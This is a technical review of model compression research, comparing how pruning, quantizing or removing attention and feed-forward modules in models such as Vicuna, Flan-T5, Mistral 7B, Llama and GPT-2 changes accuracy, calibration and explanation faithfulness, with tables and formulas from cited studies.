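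In some of the 2023 results, the errors from pruning and quantizing partly cancel. In BERT-large, quantizing the feed-forward modules reduced accuracy on T-REx, the largest part of LAMA, from 30.5% to 4.6%. Pruning 20% of their weights before quantizing raised accuracy to 8.1%. The gain is too large to be sampling error, since T-REx has about 34,000 questions. Pruning may have narrowed the range of the activations, which would make the rounding finer, but the experiment did not measure this.

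For Vicuna's attention modules, then, the 21 points are the accuracy lost by pruning a model that is also quantized. Pruning alone might lower accuracy somewhat less. Pruning was still necessary for the loss, since quantization alone had almost no effect.

### Why BoolQ loses the most

Pruning Vicuna's attention modules to 40% sparsity lowers accuracy by 21 points on BoolQ, 5 on Winogrande and 2.5 on PIQA, so BoolQ accounts for about three quarters of the drop in the three-test average. At 20% sparsity, the average understates the loss on BoolQ, where accuracy falls by 5 points, compared with only 0.5 on PIQA and 1.5 on Winogrande.

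One possible reason is that BoolQ supplies the answer in a passage, which the model can use only through attention, while PIQA and Winogrande depend more on knowledge learned in training. This is an inference from the design of the tests, and Namburi and colleagues did not examine it directly.

WizardLM-7B shows the same pattern in a weaker form. Pruning 40% of its attention weights lowers its accuracy by 10 points on BoolQ, 3 on Winogrande and 2 on PIQA. Vicuna loses twice as much on BoolQ, although the two models differ only in their later training. WizardLM stays above the majority baseline, so its loss is easier to interpret as a loss of ability.

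However, accuracy also falls most on BoolQ under other kinds of damage. Quantizing the feed-forward modules lowers Vicuna's accuracy by 22 points on BoolQ and 12 on PIQA, and WizardLM's by 18 and 10. BoolQ may simply be a fragile test, partly because its score is sensitive to a shift toward "no". The passage could still explain why the gap is so much wider with attention pruning, where the BoolQ loss is eight times the PIQA loss in Vicuna and nearly five times in WizardLM. After feed-forward quantization, the BoolQ loss is only about twice the PIQA loss in both models.

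Running the original and pruned models on BoolQ with and without the passages would directly test whether pruning mainly damaged reading. If it did, the passages would help the pruned model much less than they help the original.

### Attention pruning in encoder-decoder models

In Flan-T5-large, pruning 40% of the attention weights and quantizing the rest reduces BoolQ accuracy from 86.5% to 41.1%. Doing the same to the feed-forward modules reduces it to 79.7%. The table gives BoolQ accuracy for all four encoder-decoder models. Column headings show the sparsity level, and all results except those for the original models use 8-bit quantization.

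| | Original | Attention, 0% | Attention, 20% | Attention, 40% | Feed-forward, 0% | Feed-forward, 20% | Feed-forward, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base | 78.9 | 78.4 | 76.1 | 50.6 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 61.3 |
| Flan-T5-large | 86.5 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 41.1 | 81.7 | 81.9 | 79.7 |
| LaMini-Flan-T5, 248 million weights | 79.8 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 62.7 | 73.5 | 73.2 | 72.6 |
| LaMini-Flan-T5, 783 million weights | 83.1 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 67.8 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 79.8 |

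Pruning 20% of Flan-T5-large's attention weights barely lowers its accuracy, but accuracy collapses somewhere between 20% and 40%. The final score is only three points above that of always answering "no". A decoder that could no longer access the passage and the question would tend to give every item the same answer, so the score is consistent with a failure of cross-attention.

PIQA accuracy falls much less, from 71.6% with quantized attention to 66.2% when 40% pruning is added. One reason may be that the decoder scores the two solutions themselves, so it can still score the more plausible wording higher when its information about the goal is degraded. Winogrande adds little evidence because the original models score between 53.0% and 59.9%, not far above the majority baseline.

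Cross-attention cannot be the only reason attention becomes the more sensitive module in these models. Pruning attention at 40% lowers BoolQ accuracy by 17 and 15 points in the two LaMini models, less than the 21 points in Vicuna, which has no cross-attention. But quantizing the feed-forward modules lowers accuracy by only 6 and 3 points in the LaMini models, compared with 22 in Vicuna. The ranking reverses in the LaMini models largely because their feed-forward modules lose so much less accuracy under 8-bit quantization. Only the two Flan-T5 models lose more than Vicuna from attention pruning, at 28 and 45 points.

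Flan-T5-large and the larger LaMini model also have the same architecture and size, yet the same attention pruning lowers accuracy by three times as many points in one as in the other. Further training on different data evidently changed how well the modules withstand pruning. A result for one encoder-decoder model may therefore not hold even for a closely related one.

### Compressing cross-attention by itself

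Namburi and colleagues tested their explanation by pruning and quantizing four groups of attention modules separately: all self-attention, cross-attention, all attention in the encoder, and all attention in the decoder. They report that the results confirm the role of cross-attention. They argue that quantization leaves the knowledge in cross-attention relatively intact because it preserves every connection, whereas pruning cuts connections.

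The groups overlap and differ in size, since self-attention occurs in both the encoder and decoder, and the decoder's attention includes cross-attention. Pruning the same percentage of each removes half as many weights from cross-attention as from self-attention, so the number of weights removed cannot explain a larger accuracy loss from pruning cross-attention. Pruning the groups separately also prevents a shared magnitude threshold from removing a disproportionate number of cross-attention weights. The study presents these results only as bar charts, so they are better evidence of how the groups rank than of the exact differences between them.

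The researchers may go too far in explaining the errors in terms of "knowledge". Pruning cross-attention could cause the same errors by cutting the decoder off from the question, even if every fact stored in the model survived.

Their finding agrees with an older experiment on translation. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from an English-to-French transformer with six layers in each stack and 16 heads per attention module. They ranked the heads by attaching a switch ξ to each one, equal to 1 when the head is on, and measuring how strongly the model's loss L reacts to it:

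importance of head h = average of |∂L / ∂ξ_h|

They then removed the least important heads from one type of attention at a time, without retraining. Translation quality collapsed when they removed more than 60% of the cross-attention heads. With only 20% of the heads left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention, the model still scored around 30 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), compared with 36 for the full model.

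The fragility was concentrated near the end of the decoder. Michel and colleagues also tested keeping only the best head in a single module. When they did this to cross-attention, BLEU fell by 13.6 points in the last decoder layer, 1.6 in the layer before, and at most 0.2 in the first four. If the same holds for Flan-T5, sparing the last one or two cross-attention modules might prevent much of the collapse. This would need testing, since removing heads from a translation model is quite different from deleting scattered weights in a model that answers questions.

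### Encoder against decoder

Several studies found that the encoder tolerates pruning better than the decoder. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model and lost only 0.15 BLEU points. Their method learns which heads to remove, which helps explain why the remaining 10 were enough. *Block Pruning For Faster Transformers* (2021) reports a similar imbalance in BART, an encoder-decoder model, on summarization. With equal pressure to prune the encoder and decoder, training removed more from the encoder, in both attention and feed-forward modules. The researchers had to double the pressure on the decoder to prune the two evenly.

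Removing whole layers can instead leave more of the encoder than of the decoder. *MPruner* (2024) used the similarity between layers to shorten a T5-base model that writes questions about a text. After retraining, the model had 7 of its 12 encoder layers but only 3 of its 12 decoder layers. A decoder may need most of the weights within a layer and still have more layers than one narrow task requires, particularly if retraining lets the remaining layers adapt. Such results are weak evidence of how pruning affects Flan-T5 without retraining.

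A speech-recognition experiment suggests that a layer's position within its stack matters too. *Pruning as Regularization* (2025) pruned half of the weights in one group of four layers at a time. Pruning the first four encoder layers raised the word error rate by 1.25 percentage points, but pruning the last four lowered it by 1.72, possibly because those layers had overfitted to the training recordings. In the decoder, the early and late layers were critical, while the middle ones tolerated pruning better. The paper says the early decoder layers are fragile because they take in information from the encoder and because errors build up as the decoder generates one token after another. This buildup of errors should matter much less on BoolQ, where the model only has to score "yes" and "no".

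### Newer encoder-decoder models

Little comparable work exists on current encoder-decoder models. Most of the T5 studies date from before 2025, and they typically retrain the model for a single task. *NASH* (2023) found that even with such retraining, T5-base varied more in accuracy than BERT did at a target sparsity of 90%, and sometimes missed that target. No published test seems to prune or quantize attention and feed-forward modules separately in an encoder-decoder model released in 2025 or 2026.

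Such models are still in use. Google DeepMind released T5Gemma 2 in December 2025, and *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compares an encoder-decoder model of this design with other models on turning structured data into text. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed to run T5Gemma 2 by merging tokens, but leaves the weights unchanged.

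T5Gemma 2 would also require a different experiment, because it has no separate cross-attention modules. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, merged the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into one module. With X for the decoder's own tokens and H for the encoder's output, the module computes

Q = X W_q, K = [X; H] W_k, V = [X; H] W_v

where [X; H] places the two sequences end to end. A single softmax then divides the decoder's attention between its own tokens and the input. The same four matrices serve both purposes, so an engineer cannot prune self-attention and spare cross-attention.

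Merging self-attention and cross-attention lowered average performance only from 47.8 to 47.5 and removed 368 million weights in a test model that used merged attention from the start of its adaptation. Another variant, which kept cross-attention only in the decoder layers whose self-attention covers the whole text, removed half as many weights and lost 1.3 points. The two kinds of attention can apparently share weights with little loss in performance, but the decoder benefits from reading the input in many layers. Both variants were trained with their reduced designs, so neither result predicts how a finished model would respond to pruning.

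Merged attention could make pruning either safer or riskier. Weights that serve two purposes may be larger or more useful on average, which would help a pruning method identify the ones to keep. But each wrong deletion would damage the decoder's attention to both the question and its own answer. The largest T5Gemma 2, with 4 billion weights in each stack, would be a good model for testing this. Zhang and colleagues report that its pretrained version scores 79.3% on BoolQ, 79.2% on PIQA and 71.6% on Winogrande, high enough for a drop to be measurable on all three. The smallest version scores 57.4% on BoolQ, which is below the majority baseline even before compression.

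## Removing whole attention or feed-forward modules

Removing whole feed-forward modules reduces accuracy more than removing whole attention modules, the opposite of the order found when pruning scattered weights. Mistral 7B, a decoder-only model with 32 blocks, loses almost no accuracy on BoolQ, PIQA and Winogrande when eight of its attention modules are removed, but loses about half of its above-baseline accuracy when eight of its feed-forward modules are removed. The two rankings conflict less than they seem to, because the methods delete different amounts from different parts of the model.

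### Choosing which modules to remove

He and colleagues score each module by how much it changes the list of numbers that represents a token. With X for the list before the module and Y for the list after the residual addition:

score = 1 − cos(X, Y)

Cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The researchers computed the scores on 256 passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens long. They then deleted the lowest-scoring modules all at once, along with the normalization before each one, and did not retrain the model.

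The score depends largely on the size of the module's output relative to X. If the output is perpendicular to X and r times as long, the score is

1 − 1/√(1 + r²)

An output a tenth as long as X scores 0.005, and one as long as X scores 0.29. But an output that only lengthens X scores zero, however large it is.

Y has to include the residual. When He and colleagues compared X with the module's output alone, they picked the wrong modules. With eight attention modules removed, average accuracy on four tests was 65.3% if the score included the residual and 37.7% if it did not. (The study attributes these figures to Mistral 7B, but they match its results for Llama 2 13B.)

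### Accuracy with modules missing

The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the models. It includes the MMLU exam because MMLU scores often follow a different pattern from scores on the three commonsense tests.

| | BoolQ | PIQA | Winogrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B (32 blocks)** | 83.7 | 82.0 | 78.5 | 62.5 |
| 8 attention modules removed | 82.7 | 81.3 | 78.8 | 62.2 |
| 12 attention modules removed | 76.8 | 79.1 | 77.7 | 59.4 |
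| 8 feed-forward modules removed | 71.8 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 53.3 |
| **Llama 2 70B (80 blocks)** | 83.8 | 82.5 | 83.7 | 68.5 |
| 32 attention modules removed | 84.8 | 81.8 | 83.5 | 68.4 |
| 16 feed-forward modules removed | 53.6 | 79.2 | 81.7 | 69.1 |
| 32 feed-forward modules removed | 61.9 | 64.2 | 72.7 | 59.8 |

Removing eight attention modules from Mistral leaves at least 95% of its above-baseline accuracy on each commonsense test, while removing eight feed-forward modules leaves 45% on BoolQ, 56% on PIQA and 58% on Winogrande. The small BoolQ loss from removing attention modules may be noise, because when Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) repeated this removal in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 83.0%, which was not significant in McNemar's test.

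BoolQ accuracy is again the first of the three to fall when attention is damaged. Removing 12 attention modules lowers Mistral's accuracy by 7 points on BoolQ, 3 on PIQA and less than 1 on Winogrande. But BoolQ accuracy also changes erratically when feed-forward modules are removed. Llama 2 70B falls to 53.6% without 16 of them and rises to 61.9% without 32, although its other scores get worse. The lower figure probably reflects a shift toward answering "no" more than a loss of understanding.

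Larger models can lose a larger share of their attention modules with little effect on accuracy. Llama 2 70B loses almost no accuracy when 40% of them are removed, while Llama 3 8B's accuracy falls sharply when half are removed. The intact Llama 3 8B averages 67.6% on four tests, compared with 67.4% with eight of its 32 attention modules removed, 65.8% with 12 removed and 55.4% with 16 removed.

He, Sun and colleagues published a revised version of the study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, in February 2026. They report that removing half of Llama 3 70B's attention modules lowers performance by 1.8% and makes the model 43.4% faster, which matches the 2024 results. The averages that Tropeano and colleagues quote from the revised version differ from those in the earlier version by at most 0.1 points.

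All these comparisons are between equal numbers of removed modules, which favors removing attention because attention modules are smaller. Mistral's modules have the same dimensions as those of Llama 3.1 8B, so removing all 32 attention modules would save 1.34 billion weights, slightly fewer than the 1.41 billion the feed-forward run saved by removing eight modules.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compared removing attention modules with removing whole blocks from Gemma 3 4B, at an equal number of weights. Its method ranks attention modules by how strongly they attend to the token that marks the start of the text. Removing 23 of the 34 attention modules, which hold 12.5% of the model's weights, reduced average accuracy on eight tests to 33.1%, close to chance. Removing the same number of weights as four whole blocks left accuracy at 58.9%.

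Removing attention modules mainly saves time and working memory. Mistral generated text 23% faster without eight attention modules but only 6% faster without eight feed-forward modules. During generation, each attention module keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, so removing one frees that memory. For 32 texts of 2,048 tokens, removing half of Llama 2 13B's attention modules cuts this memory from 52 to 26 GB. The time saved grows with the length of the text. According to *GatePrune* (2025), attention takes twice as long as the feed-forward modules at about 3,000 tokens and three times as long at about 7,000.

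### Why attention modules score low

According to the 2026 version, attention modules change their input so little because each token attends to only a few others, the tokens' representations have become too similar to one another, and the outputs of attention are small.

The last reason nearly restates the score, since a small output gives a low score almost by definition. Similarity between tokens explains more. If all the tokens are represented by nearly the same numbers, averaging over them adds nearly the same thing to each, whichever tokens the module attends to.

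He and colleagues also found the redundancy in untrained models with random weights. The low scores must come partly from the transformer's design, so a low score alone doesn't show that a module learned nothing useful. In versions of MAP-Neo-7B saved at different stages of training, attention modules always scored lower than feed-forward modules. The feed-forward scores rose gradually during training, while the attention scores changed much more slowly.

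Other ways of choosing modules also favor removing attention, so the preference is not due only to the cosine score. *FINERCUT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly removed the module whose loss changed the model's final predictions least. When it removed a quarter of all modules from Llama 3 8B and 70B, most of those removed were attention modules, including every attention module from block 40 to block 70 in the 70B model. The search considered only the last 60% of the layers, so the results reveal little about how depth affects the choice, but it could remove either attention or feed-forward modules.

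The same method removed attention and feed-forward modules more evenly in Mixtral 8x7B, where each feed-forward module consists of several alternative networks called experts. The tendency to remove attention may therefore be weaker in models of this type.

### Why weight pruning gives a different ranking

Removing whole attention modules and magnitude pruning of attention weights give more similar results than the rankings suggest. Removing eight of Mistral's 32 attention modules deletes 25% of its attention weights and does little harm. In the 2023 test, magnitude pruning also did little harm up to about 30%. Both methods cause clear damage at around 40% and severe damage beyond 50%, at least in models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

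The larger difference between pruning and removal is in the feed-forward modules. Pruning a quarter of their weights hardly lowers accuracy, while removing a quarter of the modules severely lowers Mistral's accuracy. This is probably because pruning scattered weights leaves every module mostly functional, whereas removing modules eliminates whole steps of the calculation.

*Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026) compared removing low-scoring modules from Qwen3-14B with trimming the inner width of modules in all 40 blocks. At every level of pruning, trimming the feed-forward modules distorted the model's final representations less than trimming attention or removing modules of either kind. Feed-forward modules can thus be better to trim than attention modules, even if they are worse to remove. The experiment measured distortion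 on solutions to competition math problems, and this distortion may not translate directly into commonsense accuracy.

The choice of modules also matters. When He and colleagues removed eight attention modules from Mistral at random, average accuracy on four tests fell from 67.0% to 49.6%, but removing the eight lowest-scoring modules left it at 66.9%. Attention as a whole is therefore necessary, and the good results depend on finding the modules that contribute least.

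Those modules are mostly deep in the model, though usually not in the very last blocks. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, showed that information from earlier tokens matters less at that depth. They asked three models for the capitals of countries and, at a chosen layer, replaced the representations of all earlier tokens with random numbers. The models answered as well as before when the chosen layer was in roughly the top 30%, but did little better than chance when it was an early one.

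Another experiment replaced the representation of "Italy" in a question with that of "France" from another question. The swap changed the answer from Rome to Paris when made in the lower layers, but had no effect in the top third of layers, presumably because the model had already moved the information it needed to the last token.

Vicuna lost more accuracy at 40% sparsity than Mistral did without 12 of its 32 attention modules, possibly because magnitude pruning across all attention modules includes the early ones. Removing a module that normally contributes little may also cause a smaller error than pruning it, because a pruned module keeps adding its distorted output to the residual.

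Experiments support the separate parts of this explanation. They show that low-scoring attention modules are mostly deep, that removing modules at random does far more harm, and that early layers depend more on other tokens. Using these results to explain Vicuna's loss is an inference, because the pruning and removal studies used different models. A direct test would prune 40% of the weights in the lower-scoring half of Vicuna's attention modules in one run, and in the higher-scoring half in another. If the explanation is right, the second run should cause most of the damage.

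He and colleagues compared attention removal with Wanda in Llama 2 13B, deleting the same number of weights with each method. They removed at most 12 of the model's 40 attention modules, about 10% of the model, and neither method lowered average accuracy. The comparison therefore can't show which method is safer once pruning starts to lower accuracy.

### Tasks that need more of the attention modules

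Commonsense scores make attention removal look safer than it is for some other tasks. In Llama 3 8B, removing 16 attention modules lowers Winogrande accuracy from 77.7% to 72.8%, but MMLU accuracy falls from 65.5% to 38.2%. The model keeps about 80% of its above-chance accuracy on Winogrande and only a third on MMLU.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the cosine score with one based on entropy, which ranks modules by how much they increase the spread of information in the representations. Accuracy is in percent:

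| Attention modules removed | PIQA | Winogrande | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 71.7 |
| 12, cosine score | 78.7 | 72.5 | 59.9 | 67.9 |
| 16, cosine score | 69.3 | 70.2 | 27.4 | 21.2 |
| 16, entropy score | 75.1 | 70.5 | 35.9 | 30.2 |

Accuracy collapses less when modules are chosen by the entropy score, so part of the collapse comes from which modules are removed. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA falls to chance along with MMLU, even though CommonsenseQA tests commonsense, which suggests that the format matters as well as the subject. In both tests, the options are usually listed under letters and the model answers with a letter, whereas PIQA and Winogrande are scored by comparing the likelihoods of written-out sentences. The pruned model may fail to link each letter to its option, which requires moving information between tokens. Rescoring the same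 questions by the likelihood of each option's wording would test this.

Removing attention modules can lower MMLU accuracy more than removing feed-forward modules, but this depends on which modules are removed. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) removed the attention or feed-forward modules from the last third of Llama 2 7B. On HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 77.0% without the attention modules and to 52.5% without the feed-forward modules. On MMLU, it fell from 46.6% to 39.4% without the attention modules and to 43.9% without the feed-forward modules. When they kept the final block intact, removing feed-forward modules lowered MMLU accuracy more, to 39.4%, compared with 42.5% without the attention modules.

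**Arithmetic.** Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics, on sums such as 1 + 2 + 3. The intact model solved about 80% of the two-number problems and 50% of the three-number ones. Skipping attention in the upper layers reduced its accuracy to chance, whichever layer the skipping started from. But its accuracy stayed the same when they stopped updating the earlier tokens' representations halfway through the layers. The upper attention modules evidently still needed information from the numbers' representations, but those representations needed no further processing.

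He et al. found less damage on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Three of four models showed no significant loss with fewer than eight attention modules removed. The fourth, a version of Llama 2 7B trained further on mathematics, lost accuracy quickly. Their method leaves some attention in the upper layers, including the last ones, whereas Ben-Artzy and Schwartz skipped all attention above a given layer. This could explain the smaller damage, but the models and problems also differed.

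In another test by He and colleagues, a version of Llama 2 7B sorted banking questions into 77 categories, using labeled examples in a prompt of up to 14,000 tokens. Average accuracy was 65.6% with all modules, 61.4% without four attention modules and 48.0% without eight. Removing eight feed-forward modules lowered it to 39.0%. Performance held up only when two or perhaps four attention modules were removed, although He and colleagues conclude that attention removal maintains performance on this test. BoolQ, PIQA and Winogrande have much shorter prompts and would not reveal this loss.

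**Document search.** A dense retriever turns each text into a single list of numbers, which a search engine uses to match questions to documents. Lei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, applied the cosine method to E5-Mistral, a retriever built from Mistral 7B. The table gives average ranking quality on 13 search datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the second column, they removed the modules from Mistral 7B before training it for retrieval.

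| Modules removed | E5-Mistral, no further training | Mistral 7B, trained after removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| 8 attention | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| 8 feed-forward | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 16 attention | 2.7 | 53.7 |
| 16 feed-forward | 24.7 | 55.3 |

Removing attention modules harms retrieval more than removing feed-forward modules, even though removing feed-forward modules deletes about four times as many weights. Lei and colleagues suggest that a retriever needs attention to gather the meaning of the whole text into one representation, while a model that predicts the next token can often rely on nearby text. Since E5-Mistral and Mistral 7B share an architecture, which modules are dispensable must also depend on the task and the later training. Training after the removal also closes most of the gap, so a large difference before that training may be a poor guide to how the modules compare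 after it.

### Confidence and explanations when accuracy holds

Tropeano and colleagues examined whether removing attention modules changes a model in ways that accuracy does not show. They removed up to 16 attention modules, one at a time, from five models and tested the models on eight datasets, which did not include PIQA or Winogrande. Three were science and general-knowledge quizzes (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), and three tested whether a model could identify the sentiment of tweets or film reviews (TweetEval, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2). The other two were BoolQ and RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one text follows from another.

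Removing up to eight modules cost less than six points in most cases. On BoolQ, the models differed widely beyond that (accuracy in percent):

| | Original | 4 removed | 8 removed | 12 removed | 16 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 77.7 | 77.9 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.1 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.6 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 77.2 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.6 | 86.2 | 85.7 | 81.1 | 72.9 |
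| Qwen3 4B | 85.1 | 84.5 | 79.9 | 62.8 | 53.7 |

Removing half of Llama 3 8B's attention modules barely changed its BoolQ score but lowered its accuracy on ARC Easy from 81.5% to 56.4%. A stable BoolQ score is therefore weak evidence that a model is undamaged. Removing just eight of the 36 attention modules in Qwen3 4B, one of the two 2025 models tested, lowered its BoolQ score by five points.

**Calibration.** A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Tropeano and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

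ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total. If a model were 90% confident in every answer and right on 70% of them, the error would be 0.20.

Calibration worsened in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, and in 30 it fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not. A small change in a model's probabilities can alter its confidence without changing which answer is most probable, so accuracy may stay level while calibration gets worse. But the Qwen models' calibration improved on the sentiment tests. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that confidence and accuracy both fell, which narrowed the gap between them.

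**Faithfulness of explanations.** The study used two standard tools, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which estimate how much each word of the input contributed to an answer. An explanation is faithful if the words it highlights really are the ones that the model used. To check this, the researchers deleted the highlighted words and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer dropped:

comprehensiveness = average of [confidence(full text) − confidence(text without the top words)]

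They averaged over the top 10% to 50% of words, on 200 examples per dataset. A large drop means the highlighted words mattered. A companion measure, sufficiency, keeps only the highlighted words. A small drop is better here because it means those words were enough for the answer.

On BoolQ, removing eight attention modules from Llama 2 7B lowered accuracy by about one point, which was not a significant change, but lowered comprehensiveness with LIME from 0.28 to 0.11. Results for Llama 3 8B were more erratic. Removing one attention module left accuracy at 82% but lowered comprehensiveness from 0.38 to 0.09, while with four removed, comprehensiveness was 0.34. Across all models, datasets and both tools, explanations became less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations.

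These figures partly measure confidence, as Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge. A less confident model has less confidence to lose when words are removed, so its comprehensiveness tends to fall even if it relies on the same words. Some cases with stable accuracy are also uninformative. Llama 2 7B scored 49% on SST-2 with and without its attention modules, which is no better than guessing between two answers.

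The highlighted words agreed with human judgments only slightly less after removal than before. An explanation from a pruned model can therefore look about as sensible as before while describing the model's behavior less accurately. The evidence from human judgments is weaker, since four annotators marked only eight examples each per dataset and often disagreed with one another.

Tropeano and colleagues recommend checking calibration and faithfulness after each removal and stopping when either gets worse. They did not remove feed-forward modules, because accuracy would have fallen too far for the explanations to mean much. Their results therefore show that removing attention modules does harm that accuracy does not capture, but not whether it does more harm than removing feed-forward modules at the same loss of accuracy.

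## Sensitivity of single matrices, layers and weights

Experiments that compress one matrix or block at a time show that matrices within a module can differ in sensitivity as much as attention and feed-forward modules do. In LLaMA-7B's attention modules, for example, the query and key matrices are much easier to compress than the value matrix.

Most studies at this level measured perplexity or the change in a model's predictions, which are better substitutes for accuracy on some commonsense benchmarks than on others. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, compared perplexity with accuracy in compressed Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The correlation was 0.75 for PIQA, 0.45 for Winogrande and only 0.20 for BoolQ. Perplexity averages over every token of a text, whereas a BoolQ answer depends on a single token. Xu attributes Winogrande's lower correlation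 to its AFLite filtering, but PIQA went through the same filter. A ranking of matrices by their effect on perplexity may therefore hold for PIQA accuracy, but it is weak evidence about BoolQ.

### The first block of GPT-2

GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, has 12 blocks and a width of 768. Its feed-forward modules have two matrices and no gate. The model is far weaker than current models but small enough for researchers to test every matrix.

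Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, compressed one type of matrix at a time and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Their method keeps only the largest weights of a matrix, apparently 5% of them, and then approximates the result with a low-rank matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions that a matrix's outputs can take. Compressing the first feed-forward matrix in all 12 blocks raised perplexity by 34,396, 46 times the increase of 741 for the value matrices. The other types came in between, in the order query, key, second feed-forward matrix and attention output matrix, so the two feed-forward matrices were not adjacent in the ranking.

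The first feed-forward matrix of the first block was unusually sensitive to compression. Compressing it alone raised perplexity from 23 to 459,927. Compressing the corresponding matrix in the second or third block added more than 1,000 to perplexity, but from the fourth block on it added less than 4.

These figures are better for ranking matrices than for measuring how much they differ, because once a model is this badly damaged, a higher perplexity no longer means more damage. A model that gave every token in GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257, but the compressed model's was 459,927. Compressing one matrix also gave a higher perplexity than compressing its counterparts in all 12 blocks, even though the 12-block run used a lower rank.

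The method also reduced some matrices more severely than others. Basu and colleagues split the query, key and value matrices by head, into pieces with a rank of at most 64. When they compared matrix types, they reduced every matrix to rank 16, which leaves a quarter of the possible directions in each piece but only 2% in the first feed-forward matrix, whose rank can reach 768. This difference cannot explain the whole sensitivity ranking, because the second feed-forward matrix and the attention output matrix were also cut to 2% and were less sensitive than the query and key matrices.

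The spread was much smaller in a milder test, in which Basu and colleagues used Wanda to prune half of the weights in one type of matrix at a time. Perplexity rose by 1.0 when they pruned the first feed-forward matrices and by 0.1 when they pruned the query matrices, a sevenfold difference before rounding. The feed-forward matrix has four times as many weights as the query matrix, so the difference per deleted weight is less than twofold.

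Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, damaged the same model differently, by rounding the weights of one module in one block to 2 bits. Salfati describes standard 4-bit rounding as using 16 evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest weight. With 2 bits, the same scheme has only four levels and would turn the row 0.42, −0.07, 0.15, −0.90, 0.03, −0.28 into 0.42, −0.02, −0.02, −0.90, −0.02, −0.46.

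The score was the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move. With p for the original probability of each possible next token and q for its probability after compression:

D = Σ p × log(p / q)

| Blocks of GPT-2 | Attention at 2 bits | Feed-forward at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Third to fifth | 0.2–0.3 | 0.3–2.1 |
| Sixth to tenth | 0.09–0.26 | 0.09–0.29 |
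| Last | 0.80 | 0.18 |

Both studies found that the first block is the most fragile and the later middle blocks are robust. Within the first block, however, Basu and colleagues found the feed-forward module most sensitive, while Salfati found attention more sensitive.

The choice of score probably explains little of this disagreement, because the two scores are closely related. If a text followed the original model's probabilities exactly, a divergence of D would multiply perplexity by e^D. Salfati's divergence of 1.1 for the first feed-forward module corresponds to multiplying perplexity by roughly 3, and the 4.7 for attention to multiplying it by roughly 110. Low-rank compression of just one of the first feed-forward module's two matrices multiplied perplexity by 20,000.

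The compression method is a more likely explanation. Basu and colleagues found that the first block's feed-forward module uses nearly all of its possible directions, so a low-rank approximation discards information that the remaining directions cannot supply. Rounding makes every direction less precise but does not restrict the matrix to a few of them. Applying both kinds of compression to both modules and measuring both scores would test this explanation.

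Basu and colleagues also connect the first block's fragility to how errors travel through the model. They measured the size of an error relative to the vector representing a token, and tracked this ratio from block to block. In GPT-2 Small, it shrank at every step. That makes the fragility harder to explain, since an error in the first block has the most blocks in which to fade. A simpler explanation is that the first block increases the vector's magnitude about 11-fold, so most of what the later blocks receive comes from the first block, and damage there affects nearly all of it.

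### Depth in larger models

Larger models depend less on any one block. In Mistral 7B, pruning half the weights in a single block with Wanda raised perplexity by at most 0.07. Basu and colleagues also looked for the highest sparsity at which pruning the first block adds less than 100 to perplexity, and found it was 50% in GPT-2 Small, 80% in Qwen3-8B and 95% in Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B have the same width, so width alone does not determine how robust the first block is.

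Removing a single block from Llama 2 7B often does little harm. Basu and colleagues tested this for 31 of the model's 32 blocks, and in 21 cases perplexity rose by less than 0.5.

The block removals that give the best perplexity do not always give the best accuracy. Basu and colleagues compared two sets of four blocks to delete from Llama 2 7B. Removing blocks mainly from the middle of the model gave a perplexity of 8.6 and an average accuracy of 65.1% on four tests, including PIQA and Winogrande. Removing deep blocks gave a slightly worse perplexity, 8.8, but a higher accuracy, 68.2%. They used only 300 questions per test, so the accuracy gap is uncertain.

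### Low-rank approximation and the value matrix

A low-rank approximation replaces an m × n matrix W with the product of two thinner ones:

W ≈ LR

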